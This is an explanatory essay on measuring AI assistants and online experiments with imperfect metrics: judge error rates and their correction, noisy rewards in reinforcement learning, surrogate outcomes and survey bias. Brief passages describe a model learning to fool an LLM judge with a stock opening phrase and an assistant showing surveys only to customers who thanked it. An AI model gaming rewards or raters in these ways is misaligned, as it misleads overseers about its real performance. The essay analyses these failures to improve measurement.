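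The false-pass rate is the share of real failures that the rule counts as successes, here 60/140, or 43 per cent. The false-fail rate is the share of real successes that it counts as failures, here 20/260, or 8 per cent. People often confuse the false-pass rate with the share of passes that are wrong, which is 60/300, or 20 per cent. The 20 per cent figure matters for billing. If a vendor charged $0.99 for each of the month's 7,050 passes, about $1,396 of the bill would be for about 1,410 unsolved problems. The 43 per cent figure matters more for improving the assistant, because it is the share of the assistant's failures that the metric misses.

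A stricter rule that counts only the 2,350 problems customers confirmed as solved might remove nearly all the false passes. But if the assistant solved 65 per cent of the 9,400 problems, or 6,110, the rule would miss at least 3,760 of them, a false-fail rate of about 62 per cent.

False passes and false fails partly cancel in an average, so a small gap between the measured and true rates doesn't show that a metric is accurate on individual cases. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested a language model that judged whether recommended items were in a shop's or film site's catalogue. The model made 8 false passes and 16 false fails relative to human labels, but these 24 errors changed the overall rate by only 4 percentage points.

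The people who labelled those items could see the judge's verdict on the form, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The researchers tested for this, but their test had only a 35 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point effect. The support firm should therefore hide the rule's verdict from its auditors. It should also have two people judge some of the same conversations, because the audit treats staff judgements as correct and staff make mistakes too.

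### Correcting the measured rate

An audit of 400 conversations takes time, and the firm may not want to repeat it every month. If the error rates stay the same, it can use them to correct later measurements. Let t be the true success rate, m the measured rate, a the false-pass rate and b the false-fail rate. The rule passes a share 1 − b of the solved conversations and a share a of the unsolved ones, so

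m = t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a.

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in t gives

m = a + t(1 − a − b),

and solving for t gives

t = (m − a)/(1 − a − b),

or, in words,

true rate = (measured − false-pass)/(1 − false-fail − false-pass).

For the audited month this is (0.75 − 0.429)/(1 − 0.077 − 0.429) = 0.321/0.495, or 65 per cent, as it should be. The formula requires a + b to be less than 1. If a + b equals 1, the rule passes solved and unsolved conversations equally often, so a pass gives no information about whether a conversation was solved.

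*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation and traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Statisticians use the formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for scores from language models that grade other models' answers.

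The two error rates also determine whether an uncorrected score is too high or too low. False passes and false fails cancel out when (1 − t)a = tb, which is at a true rate of a/(a + b). Below that rate, false passes outnumber false fails and the score is too high. Above it, the score is too low. For the support firm, the rule overstates the assistant's true rate until that rate reaches 85 per cent. The errors also make improvements look smaller, so a ten-point rise in the assistant's true rate would raise the measured rate by only about five points.

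Suppose that next month the measured rate is 80 per cent of another 9,400 conversations. The corrected rate is (0.80 − 0.429)/0.495, or 75 per cent. Its standard error, from the formula that Lee and colleagues give, is

√[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − t)²a(1 − a)/u + t²b(1 − b)/s]/(1 − a − b),

where n is the number of new conversations, and u and s are the numbers of unsolved and solved conversations in the audit. With n = 9,400, u = 140 and s = 260, this is about 3.4 percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 68 to 82 per cent. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the audit, so measuring more conversations would hardly help.

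The firm could instead have used the shares of passes and fails that the audit found were really solved, which were 80 and 20 per cent. Applying those shares to next month gives 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 68 per cent, seven points below the corrected rate. The two methods agree for the audited month but differ afterwards because this one holds those shares constant, while the correction holds the error rates constant. If the assistant gets better but customers behave as before, the error rates should stay the same while a larger share of the passes becomes genuine, and 75 per cent is right. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction because it can stay unbiased when the new cases differ from the audited ones. But if the extra silence comes from customers who have become more likely to give up, the false-pass rate has risen and both methods give too high a figure. The firm would need a new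 audit to find out which has happened.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes a similar point about comparing models, which is that reusing one model's audit for another assumes the judge makes each kind of mistake equally often on both. The assumption can also fail between groups of customers. In the earlier example of customers writing in a second language, 80 per cent of conversations ended in silence in both groups, but the assistant had solved 70 per cent of one group's problems and 50 per cent of the other's. The overall false-pass rate was 39 per cent (1,040 of 2,640 failures ended in silence), and there were no false fails. Correcting both groups with those figures gives (0.80 − 0.394)/(1 − 0.394), or 67 per cent for each. This is the correct overall average, but it hides the 20-point difference between the groups. To correct each group properly, the firm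 would need to audit enough conversations in each language to estimate separate error rates.

When an audit contains few cases of one kind, the correction can produce impossible rates. The study of catalogue recommendations had only three labelled items from outside its film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero. This happens whenever the estimated false-pass rate is higher than the measured rate. Lee and colleagues suggest judging a small pilot sample first, perhaps ten cases of each kind, then collecting more of the kind that adds most to the uncertainty. The support firm's staff won't know which kind a conversation is until they have judged it, so this advice is easier to follow for someone who already has labelled cases.

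The correction works best when the measure is already fairly accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its false-fail rate was 13 per cent and its false-pass rate 3 per cent. The correction divides by 1 − 0.13 − 0.03, or 0.84, which multiplies any sampling error in the measured rate by about 1.2, compared with about 2 for the support firm. The researchers applied the correction to 65,704 pairs and acknowledged that it assumes the same error rates across all of them.

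### Training with an imperfect verifier

The firm can't tell from a corrected monthly rate which conversations the rule got wrong. That is a problem for reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises individual replies. Cai, Wang and colleagues adapt the correction for reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). They studied models learning to solve maths problems, where a program compares the final answer with a key. The program can reject a correct answer because of its format, while a language model acting as judge can accept a wrong one.

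They describe the verifier as a noisy channel. Each answer has a true reward R*, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, but the learning algorithm receives only the verifier's reward R. The verifier turns a 0 into a 1 with probability ρ₀, the false-pass rate, and a 1 into a 0 with probability ρ₁, the false-fail rate. The average reward for an answer of known quality is then

E[R | R*] = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)R*,

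which is the equation for the measured rate with a single answer in place of a month of conversations.

Their backward correction inverts this equation and replaces each reward with

(R − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

With the support audit's error rates, a pass would earn (1 − 0.429)/0.495, or 1.16, and a fail (0 − 0.429)/0.495, or −0.87. Solved conversations pass 92 per cent of the time, so their average reward is 0.92 × 1.16 − 0.08 × 0.87, or 1 apart from rounding. Unsolved ones pass 43 per cent of the time, so their average is 0.43 × 1.16 − 0.57 × 0.87, or 0 apart from rounding. These averages are correct, although individual rewards are still wrong. But when the two error rates add up to nearly 1, the rewards become very large and training becomes unstable.

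The forward correction avoids that division and needs only the false-fail rate, ρ₁. It gives each pass a weight of ρ₁ and each fail a weight of ρ₁ − 1. For the support firm, these weights would be 0.08 and −0.92. Solved conversations then average 0 and unsolved ones −0.49. The algorithm learns mostly by making bad answers less probable, which leaves more probability for good ones.

To estimate the false-fail rate during training, Cai and colleagues send a random share of the rejected answers to a small language model called TinyV. Suppose, with invented figures, that the checker accepts 300 answers and rejects 700, and that TinyV reviews 70 of the rejections and overturns 6. TinyV reviewed a tenth of the rejections, so the estimated number of false fails is 60, and the false-fail rate is 60/(300 + 60), or 17 per cent. This calculation assumes that nearly every accepted answer is correct.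 That may be reasonable for a maths checker, but it does not hold for the support firm, where a fifth of passes are wrong.

Denominators also matter when reading published error figures. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis in which over 38 per cent of the answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. That figure is a share of rejections, so the false-fail rate could be much lower or higher. In the support audit, for example, 20 per cent of the rejections were wrong, but the false-fail rate was 8 per cent.

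In the main experiment with real verifier errors, the researchers trained four small models on maths problems and tested them on six sets of competition and course questions. The figures are the average percentage of questions answered correctly on a single attempt.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
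| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The corrected method scored highest for every model, beating the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Using the language model as the only judge did worse than the plain checker for every model, and it left the Llama model worse than before training. The correction helped less consistently when a model had eight attempts at each problem and needed only one to be right. It raised the DeepSeek model's score from 66.2 to 69.1 per cent, but the smaller Qwen model scored 42.4 per cent with the correction and 42.6 with the plain checker, and the Llama model scored 26.8 with the correction and 27.7 with the plain checker.

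Other experiments added artificial errors to accurate rewards. With a false-pass rate of 10 per cent and a false-fail rate of 20 per cent, both corrections brought most models close to the results of training on accurate rewards. Wrong estimates of the false-fail rate harmed the forward correction less than the backward one. In a harsher test, the false-pass rate was 20 per cent and the false-fail rate was 5 or 45 per cent, depending on the answer's format. Uncorrected training reduced the smaller Qwen model's average from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9 per cent.

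It is less clear why the corrections help. If the error rates are constant, the uncorrected rewards already favour correct answers on average. With the support firm's figures, a solved conversation would earn an average of 0.92 and an unsolved one 0.43, so the algorithm would still favour solving problems, though the difference in reward would be about half what it would be without errors. Cai and colleagues point out that their training method, GRPO, normally subtracts the average reward for a group of answers and divides by the spread. This would cancel either correction, so they leave that step out of the corrected versions. Some of the improvement may come from this change to the algorithm rather than from knowing the error rates.

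Constant error rates are also a strong assumption. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language-model judges, including GPT-4o, accepted between 35 and 66.8 per cent of wrong answers that opened with the words "Let's solve this problem step by step". A correction based on the average error rate would still give such an answer a positive reward each time it passed, and a model could learn to open every answer that way. For such errors, Cai and colleagues recommend making the verifier harder to fool or estimating its reliability separately for different kinds of answer.

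## Standing in for outcomes that arrive late

The support firm can find out from an audit within a few weeks whether the assistant solved a customer's problem. The firm also wants its customers to stay, but it won't know whether they have until their annual subscriptions come up for renewal. Doctors who want patients to live longer and schools that want pupils to earn a good living face the same delay. In each case, somebody will eventually record the outcome, but too late to guide the decision.

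Even a simple test takes a long time if its outcome is renewal. Suppose 80 per cent of the invented firm's customers renew, and a new version of the assistant would raise that to 81 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level, the firm needs about 16 × 0.8 × 0.2/0.01², or 25,600 customers on each version. At 10,000 conversations a month, each with a different customer, enrolling both groups would take just over five months. The firm would then wait up to another year for the last customers to renew or leave, and by then it would probably have replaced both versions.

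Large platforms have more users, but they don't have more time to wait for outcomes. In August 2026, Sigerson and colleagues published the conclusions of a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts said a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, and an earlier survey of 13 organisations had found that most experiments ran for two weeks or less. The workshop's standard problem was to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect a platform's number of daily users six months later, using only seven days of data on clicks, likes, comments and return visits.

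### When a short-term measure can replace a later outcome

A surrogate is a short-term measure used to predict a treatment's effect on a later outcome. The treatment is whatever the experiment changes, such as a drug or a software version. Cancer researchers use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. Companies often call the later outcome their north star, meaning the recorded metric closest to the goal.

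An early measure that correlates with a later outcome may still be a poor substitute for it. Customers who open a firm's newsletter may renew more often because they already like the product. In that case, a more enticing subject line would get more customers to open it without increasing renewals.

The statistician Ross Prentice set a stricter standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A measure counts as a surrogate only if testing whether a treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Newsletter opens fail this standard because the new subject line affects opens but not renewals. Prentice also proposed conditions for checking a surrogate in practice. The central one is that, among people with the same surrogate value, outcomes have the same average and spread whether or not people received the treatment. According to Molenberghs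 (2002), these conditions are hard to verify, and they are equivalent to Prentice's definition only when the surrogate and the outcome each have two possible values.

### The surrogate index

One short-term measure rarely meets Prentice's condition, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several into a single prediction of the later outcome. The method needs two datasets, neither of which is complete.

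| | Treatment, W | Short-term measures, S | Later outcome, Y | Background, X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Known | Known | Not yet known | Known |
| Past records | Unknown | Known | Known | Known |

The surrogate index is the average outcome, in the past records, of people with given short-term measures and a given background:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, past records].

An analyst estimates this function from the past records, uses it to predict the outcome of everyone in the experiment, and compares the average prediction in the two groups. When the function is linear, this amounts to multiplying each short-term effect by a coefficient and adding up the results. Suppose the invented firm's past records give

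predicted renewal rate = 0.70 + 0.02 × weekly logins − 0.05 × repeat contacts.

If the new version of the assistant raises logins by 0.5 a week and lowers repeat contacts by 0.1 per customer, the predicted effect on renewals is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 1.5 percentage points. The firm would have this figure after a month.

Athey and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, the effect on the index equals the effect on the later outcome. Below, ⊥ means "is independent of", | means "given", and P records which data set a person belongs to. Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with the treatment, and Y(0) is the outcome without it. S(1) and S(0) are the corresponding values of S.

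1. Unconfoundedness: W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, P = experiment. Among people with the same background, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Random assignment guarantees this.
2. Surrogacy: W ⊥ Y | S, X, P = experiment. This is Prentice's condition. Once the firm knows a customer's logins, repeat contacts and background, knowing which version she used would not improve its prediction of whether she renews.
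3. Comparability: P ⊥ Y | S, X. Customers with the same measures and background renew at the same rate in the experiment as in the past records. The records must also include customers like those in the experiment, or there is nothing to compare.

The firm can't test the second and third assumptions with these data, because nobody in either data set has both a known treatment and a known outcome. It has to justify them by argument or wait for the outcomes to arrive.

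Adding measures can make surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser that uses clicks as the only surrogate for purchases. Its past data come from informative advertisements, which people clicked because they wanted the item. If it then ran a clickbait advertisement, it would predict a large effect on purchases even if the advertisement sold nothing. Also measuring time spent on the seller's website would reveal some of the difference between the two kinds of advertisement, since people who were tricked into clicking tend to leave. Similarly, several tests are a better measure of a school than one, because it is harder to teach to all of them.

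Athey and colleagues checked the method against a job-training experiment in four Californian locations with nine years of outcomes. They set aside the later outcomes in Riverside and the treatment records in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, then tried to recover Riverside's long-term effect from the remaining data. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare receipt gave a close estimate. For employment, the standard error was also 35 per cent smaller than with the full nine years, because the index leaves out changes in people's working lives that are unrelated to the short-term measures. However, the four locations were testing similar training in one state, so comparability was more likely to hold than it would be for a new kind of programme. Athey and colleagues propose a library of indices that have passed such checks, each for one kind of intervention.

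*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) also reports encouraging results from a company, where surrogate index estimates after the first month were indistinguishable from the effects on revenue over 18 months. Choosing which customers to treat using only their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy.

The smaller standard errors of a surrogate index can give false confidence. Participants in the 2026 workshop pointed out that the index's confidence interval covers only sampling error and assumes that surrogacy holds. If a precise estimate later turns out to be wrong, people in the company may stop trusting the whole method.

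### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate but worsen the outcome, even when people with higher surrogate values do better. This is called the surrogate paradox. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes how it could happen at a streaming service. Suppose, using invented figures, that the service has 8,000 settled subscribers with plenty of free time and 2,000 wavering ones with little, and a new home page suits the settled group.

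| | Hours a week, old page | Hours a week, new page | Stay, old page | Stay, new page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 settled subscribers | 10 | 12 | 95 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 2,000 wavering subscribers | 2 | 1.5 | 50 per cent | 40 per cent |
| All 10,000 | 8.4 | 9.9 | 86 per cent | 84 per cent |

On the old page, settled subscribers watch eight more hours than wavering ones and are 45 percentage points more likely to stay, or about 5.6 points per hour. An index based on that relationship predicts that 1.5 extra hours will raise retention by more than eight points, but retention falls by two points.

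The mistake is to treat the whole difference between the groups as an effect of viewing. Free time makes people both watch more and more likely to keep paying, so it confounds the relationship. The index could avoid the mistake if the service recorded each subscriber's group and estimated the relationship separately in each, but logs seldom record free time. For cases where past records contain only a rough measure of such a trait, *What Should an Experiment Measure?* (2026) recommends that the experiment collect both that measure and a more detailed one, so that the analyst can link the two data sets. The detailed measure should not distinguish more levels than the rough one can separate. In a test on data from Job Corps, an American training programme, this approach produced less bias than methods that used the rough measure alone.

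The best-known case comes from medicine. In the 1980s, doctors often gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress frequent extra heartbeats, because patients who had them were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs also saved lives. Its doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose extra beats were suppressed. Of the 755 patients who then received encainide or flecainide, 63 (8.3 per cent) died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 (3.5 per cent) of the 743 who received a placebo.

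The surrogate probably failed in two ways. Extra beats were partly a sign of a damaged heart, so removing them did not repair the damage. The drugs could also provoke dangerous rhythms, which affected survival independently of the extra beats. Measuring the extra beats more accurately would not have fixed either problem.

### What the platforms agree on

The trial shows that a reversal is possible, but not how often one happens in ordinary software tests. The 2026 workshop addressed this question. Its organisers drafted a list of propositions, which the participants spent eight hours discussing and refining. The published paper separates the public evidence for each proposition from what participants agreed on.

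| Proposition | Public evidence | Participants' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Effects seldom change sign between the short and long run | Netflix's comparison of 200 tests; a Microsoft search that found no significant effect becoming significant in the opposite direction; a Google report that short-run effects usually point the right way | Most did not consider reversals a common problem, and thought publications overstate them because they are interesting |
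| The short-run version of the outcome is hard to beat as a surrogate | The same Netflix comparison | Broad agreement, with named exceptions |
| Surrogates learned from experiments are preferable to those learned from observational records | A 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, in which observational methods were often biased and sometimes got the sign wrong | Broad agreement, provided a platform has enough long experiments |
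| Simple surrogates are usually more useful than elaborate ones | None cited | General agreement, because managers want to know why a surrogate moved |

Much of this rests on private experience that outsiders can't check, and the experts work mainly for companies that depend on short tests. The experiments behind it are also a selected group, because teams usually stop a test early if its effect is very large and reserve long tests for important changes. Tests of obviously bad changes therefore seldom run long enough to show whether the short-run effect predicted the long-run effect well. According to the paper itself, systematic public evidence on how effects develop is scarce.

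An autosurrogate is the short-run version of an outcome. For example, a streaming service can use average daily viewing over two weeks to predict average daily viewing over two months. Participants mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the same decision as the long-run outcome, which is easier than predicting the size of the effect. They also named cases in which an autosurrogate works badly. "Active this month" has no obvious equivalent in a two-week test. Travel bookings are too rare to count in a few days, and a platform that can raise revenue now in ways that reduce engagement may lose revenue later.

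Even if an early estimate of an effect has the right sign, its size may be far off. Participants noted that on social media the effect of a ranking change on daily users can take about a month to reach half its final value. If the effect approaches that value at a steady exponential rate, only 1 − 0.5^(7/30), or 15 per cent, of the final effect has appeared by the seventh day, so a team running a seven-day test could dismiss the change as trivial. Effects can also shrink over time. At Pinterest, a badge on the app's icon raised daily users by 7 per cent soon after the experiment began and by 2.5 per cent later.

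### Netflix's 200 tests

The most detailed evidence comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. For 1,098 test versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, they used the first 14 days of data to predict each member's average daily outcome over 63 days. About 95 per cent of the time, the prediction led to the same statistical conclusion (better, worse or no significant difference) as waiting the full 63 days.

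The task was easier than that figure suggests. About 79 per cent of the 63-day results were not significant, so a program that always answered "no significant difference" would have matched about 79 per cent. About 86.5 per cent of the 14-day results were not significant, so the conclusions must have differed for at least 7.5 per cent of versions. The published shares are approximate, but they fit agreement of about 92 per cent better than 95 per cent. Some agreement is also expected because the first 14 days make up 22 per cent of the 63.

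Precision and recall are more informative. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the surrogate, 79 per cent also passed at 63 days (precision). Of the versions that passed at 63 days, Netflix would have launched 65 per cent (recall). At these rates, for every 100 versions that passed at 63 days, Netflix would have launched about 82 versions, made up of 65 that passed and 17 that did not. None of the versions selected by the surrogate was significantly harmful at 63 days.

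Zhang and colleagues argue that faster testing makes up for the 35 missed winners. At 65 per cent recall, Netflix would need about 53 per cent more tests to find the same number of winners, and shortening tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many tests. This assumes that further tests cost little and that the extra ideas are as good as the earlier ones.

### Reversals in practice

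Sixty-three days may also be too short to count as the long run. Sigerson and colleagues list several changes whose effects reversed, some after more than 63 days.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook filtered notifications to send only relevant ones | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook removed quality terms, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group | After one month, activity was higher on most measures, with impressions up about 0.4 per cent | After two years, overall activity was lower |
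| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5 per cent | After three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group |
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining their queries | Users gradually lost confidence and came back less often |

All four changes affected the quality or relevance of what people saw, one of the areas where participants expected reversals. (The others were aggressive charging in games and some pricing experiments.) Poor results can keep people busy for a while, because a searcher who doesn't find what she wants types another query, and a reader who falls for a misleading headline has still clicked on it. An optimiser set to raise the number of queries or clicks over a few days would have chosen worse search results and more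 clickbait.

These cases show why reversals can be rare and still matter. In an invented example, a platform tests 1,000 changes and 20 reverse, so the short-run result has the right sign for 98 per cent of them. But an optimiser looks for the changes that raise the short-run number most, and changes that trade quality for activity raise it quickly, so the optimiser could pick most of the 20.

Optimisation can also break a surrogate that used to work. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform that finds, across past experiments, that engagement on day 7 correlates with engagement on day 60. The platform then sends its users a notification every seven days, and the day-7 metric rises because many of them open the app in response. In the past, people came back on day 7 because they were forming a habit, but the notification produces the visit without the habit. A day-7 visit no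 longer predicts day-60 engagement as it did, which violates the surrogate index's comparability assumption. Participants generally agreed that a surrogate works well only for the class of experiment it came from, so a platform shouldn't apply an index learned from notification tests to ranking tests.

### Learning a surrogate from past experiments

A company with many finished experiments can use them instead of observational records. It can estimate each experiment's effect on a short-term measure and on the later outcome, then check whether changes that raised the short-term measure also raised the later outcome. Because each experiment was randomised, this avoids the confounding in the streaming example.

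If we plot each experiment's effects on logins and renewals as one point and fit a line, the line is biased, because both effects are estimated from the same people. If chance puts more enthusiastic customers on the new version, they will log in more and renew more, so both estimates will be too high, or too low if chance puts those customers on the old version. These shared errors make the points slope upwards even if no change had any real effect.

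Write x and y for the true effects in an experiment and e and f for the errors in estimating them. If the errors are unrelated to the true effects, then

Cov(x + e, y + f) = Cov(x, y) + Cov(e, f).

*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows that when each experiment divides n people equally between two versions, the last term is 4/n times the average covariance of the two measures among people on the same version. The term therefore shrinks as each experiment gets larger, but adding more experiments does not change it. This matters online, where most changes have small effects and the errors can be as large as the effects.

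With invented figures, suppose a site tests headlines, and the more enticing ones win clicks but disappoint readers. Across experiments, the true effects on clicks have a variance of 1, and their covariance with the true effects on retention is −0.5. Each extra unit of clicks thus goes with half a unit less retention. Among individual readers the relationship is the opposite, since keen readers both click more and stay longer, so the errors have a positive covariance of 3. The error in clicks has a variance of 4. The fitted slope is

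(−0.5 + 3)/(1 + 4) = 0.5.

The site would conclude that clickbait improves retention. With ten times as many people in each experiment, the slope would be (−0.5 + 0.3)/(1 + 0.4), or −0.14, which has the right sign but is still far too close to zero. If both groups in every experiment got the same headline, the slope would be 3/4, even though there would be no effects to relate. Sigerson and colleagues suggest a similar demonstration, in which analysts reshuffle who was on which version and fit the line again.

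Splitting each experiment removes the shared error. The site randomly divides the people in every experiment into halves A and B, each with readers on both versions, and estimates both effects in each half. It then compares the effect on clicks in half A with the effect on retention in half B. The true effects are the same in both halves, apart from chance, but the errors are independent because the halves contain different people. The covariance is now −0.5, which is the correct value.

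The denominator of the slope needs attention too. Each half has half as many people, so the error variance for clicks doubles to 8, and an ordinary regression across the halves gives −0.5/(1 + 8), or −0.06. The sign is right, but noise in the estimated effect on clicks has flattened the line. To correct this, the site can replace the variance with the covariance between the two halves' estimates for clicks, which contains no shared error either:

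slope = Cov(clicks in A, retention in B)/Cov(clicks in A, clicks in B) = −0.5/1 = −0.5.

The 2023 paper by Bibaut and colleagues derives an estimator of this form and shows that it approaches the true slope as experiments accumulate, even if each experiment stays small. A firm can compute it from a few averages per experiment if it saved them separately for each half. The slope describes only the part of a change's effect that passes through the surrogate. If changes also affect retention directly, the 2024 paper must also assume that these direct effects are unrelated to the effects on the surrogate.

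Flattening is useful, however, when the goal is the best guess at each experiment's true effect, because a noisy estimate should count for less in such a guess. To make such guesses, Coey and Cunningham (2019), in *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting*, predicted the effect in one part of each experiment from the results in the other, using several metrics. On 226 tests of Facebook's News Feed, this reduced the mean squared prediction error by 44 per cent compared with using each estimate unadjusted.

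### Choosing among candidate surrogates

Removing the shared error gives a better estimate of one surrogate's relationship with the outcome, but it may not help a firm choose between surrogates. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) gives an example with two candidates. Surrogate A has a true covariance with the north star of 1.0 and an error covariance of 1.0. Surrogate B has a true covariance of 0.8 and an error covariance of 0.4. A is the better surrogate. Before correction, the totals are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the error covariances reduces the gap to 0.2. The ranking is the same, but the uncertainty from having few experiments is as large as before, so the firm would need sixteen times as many experiments to be equally sure of the ranking.

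The example works because the better candidate also has the larger shared error. In the headline example, the shared error was misleading. Provenzano examined 262 experiments and 69 candidate metrics at Zalando, an online fashion retailer, and used split experiments to measure how well each candidate tracked the north star. Ranking the candidates by shared error gave a similar order, with a correlation of 0.65. Metrics that were correlated among individual customers also tended to respond together to changes in the shop.

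In simulations based on those experiments, two candidate metrics were ranked correctly 81.7 per cent of the time with no correction for the shared error, and 64.3 per cent of the time with the most aggressive correction. A mild correction, which adjusted only for noise in the candidate metric, did best at 85.4 per cent. Zalando's north star was very noisy, with only about a tenth of the variation in its estimated effects reflecting real ones, and corrections should do better where the north star is cleaner. On real experiments set aside for testing, the methods ranked in nearly the predicted order, but no single difference was statistically significant. A firm can find out which method suits its own data by splitting its past experiments, as Provenzano did.

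It can also skip the ranking and estimate which launch rule would have improved the north star most. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix compared rules based on its existing proxy and a new one across 123 past tests. The new proxy did better, and Netflix adopted it. Such comparisons also need split data, with some customers used to make each decision and others to measure its payoff. When Provenzano used the same customers for both, the apparent reward from the uncorrected method rose from 0.249 to 0.562. But splitting leaves fewer customers for each decision than a real test would have, so the results are generally biased as estimates of how a method performs on a full sample, as Kessler, McQueen and Rokkanen (2025) show in *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting*.

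All these methods need some experiments that ran long enough to record the later outcome. Participants in the 2026 workshop broadly agreed that even a few are valuable for checking a surrogate, although learning a surrogate from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the surrogate has components. The invented support firm has none, so it could start by testing one important change. If it kept a random 500 of each month's 10,000 customers on the old version for a year, it would have 6,000 to compare with 114,000 on the new one. Once the last renewals came in, the standard error of the difference would be about half a percentage point, which is small enough to detect a two-point fall that the surrogate had not predicted but too large to confirm a one-point gain.

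## Making opinion and quality checkable

The support firm can see at the renewal date whether a customer stayed, but it can't tell from its log whether a reply was clear, tactful or worth reading. Someone has to judge those qualities. To turn these judgements into a target, the firm can ask its customers, have experts write down what a good reply contains, or use a language model to grade replies.

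### Asking customers

Rating buttons record the opinions of whoever chooses to press them, whereas a firm can send a survey to a random sample. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a day-long workshop with 18 participants, mostly from seven large online platforms. They point out that a small fraction of users often accounts for most clicks and likes, and that people can game these signals. A random sample avoids some of these problems, even though it covers few people. The user's state of mind also matters. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) places signals on a spectrum from impulsive to deliberative, and a quick thumbs-up is probably more impulsive than an answer to a question the next day.

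Non-response can bias a survey even when customers are selected at random. Suppose the invented firm surveys all 10,000 customers, of whom 6,000 would say that the assistant helped and 4,000 would say that it didn't. If 10 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second reply, the firm receives 600 yeses and 200 noes. It would report 75 per cent satisfaction when the true figure is 60. A larger survey with the same response rates would have the same bias. As with the conversations that lacked a closing event, the firm would do better to follow up a random sample of the missing cases, in this case by telephoning some of the 9,200 people who didn't reply.

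An optimiser can also change who replies. If the assistant chose when to show the survey, it could learn to show it only to customers who had just thanked it. The chat server should choose instead.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. Several workshop participants had found that people often answer differently when asked whether a post angers them and whether it would anger others. People seldom choose anything below 4 on five-point scales. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly favourable options, from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding". Some platforms try different wordings until the answers correlate with a quality measure they already use. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A match obtained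 by choosing the question this way is not independent evidence that either measure is valid.

Because few people answer surveys, platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If half of all users would say yes, and the model predicts yes for half of all users, a correlation of 0.2 means that 60 per cent of the users with a predicted yes would say yes, as would 40 per cent of the rest. Such predictions can help a platform decide which of a thousand posts to show first, but they are little evidence of whether a particular customer was satisfied. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some kinds of content than for others.

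Predicted answers are riskier as a reward. If satisfied customers happened to receive longer replies in the past, the model may predict satisfaction from length. An assistant trained on its predictions could lengthen every reply without satisfying more customers.

### What platforms gained and lost

Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, comments and viewing time. This keeps people on the platform longer. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a more chronological feed in 2020, the time those users spent fell by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. The workshop considered what happens when platforms combine engagement with other signals, such as survey answers, quality scores and the controls that let users hide posts.

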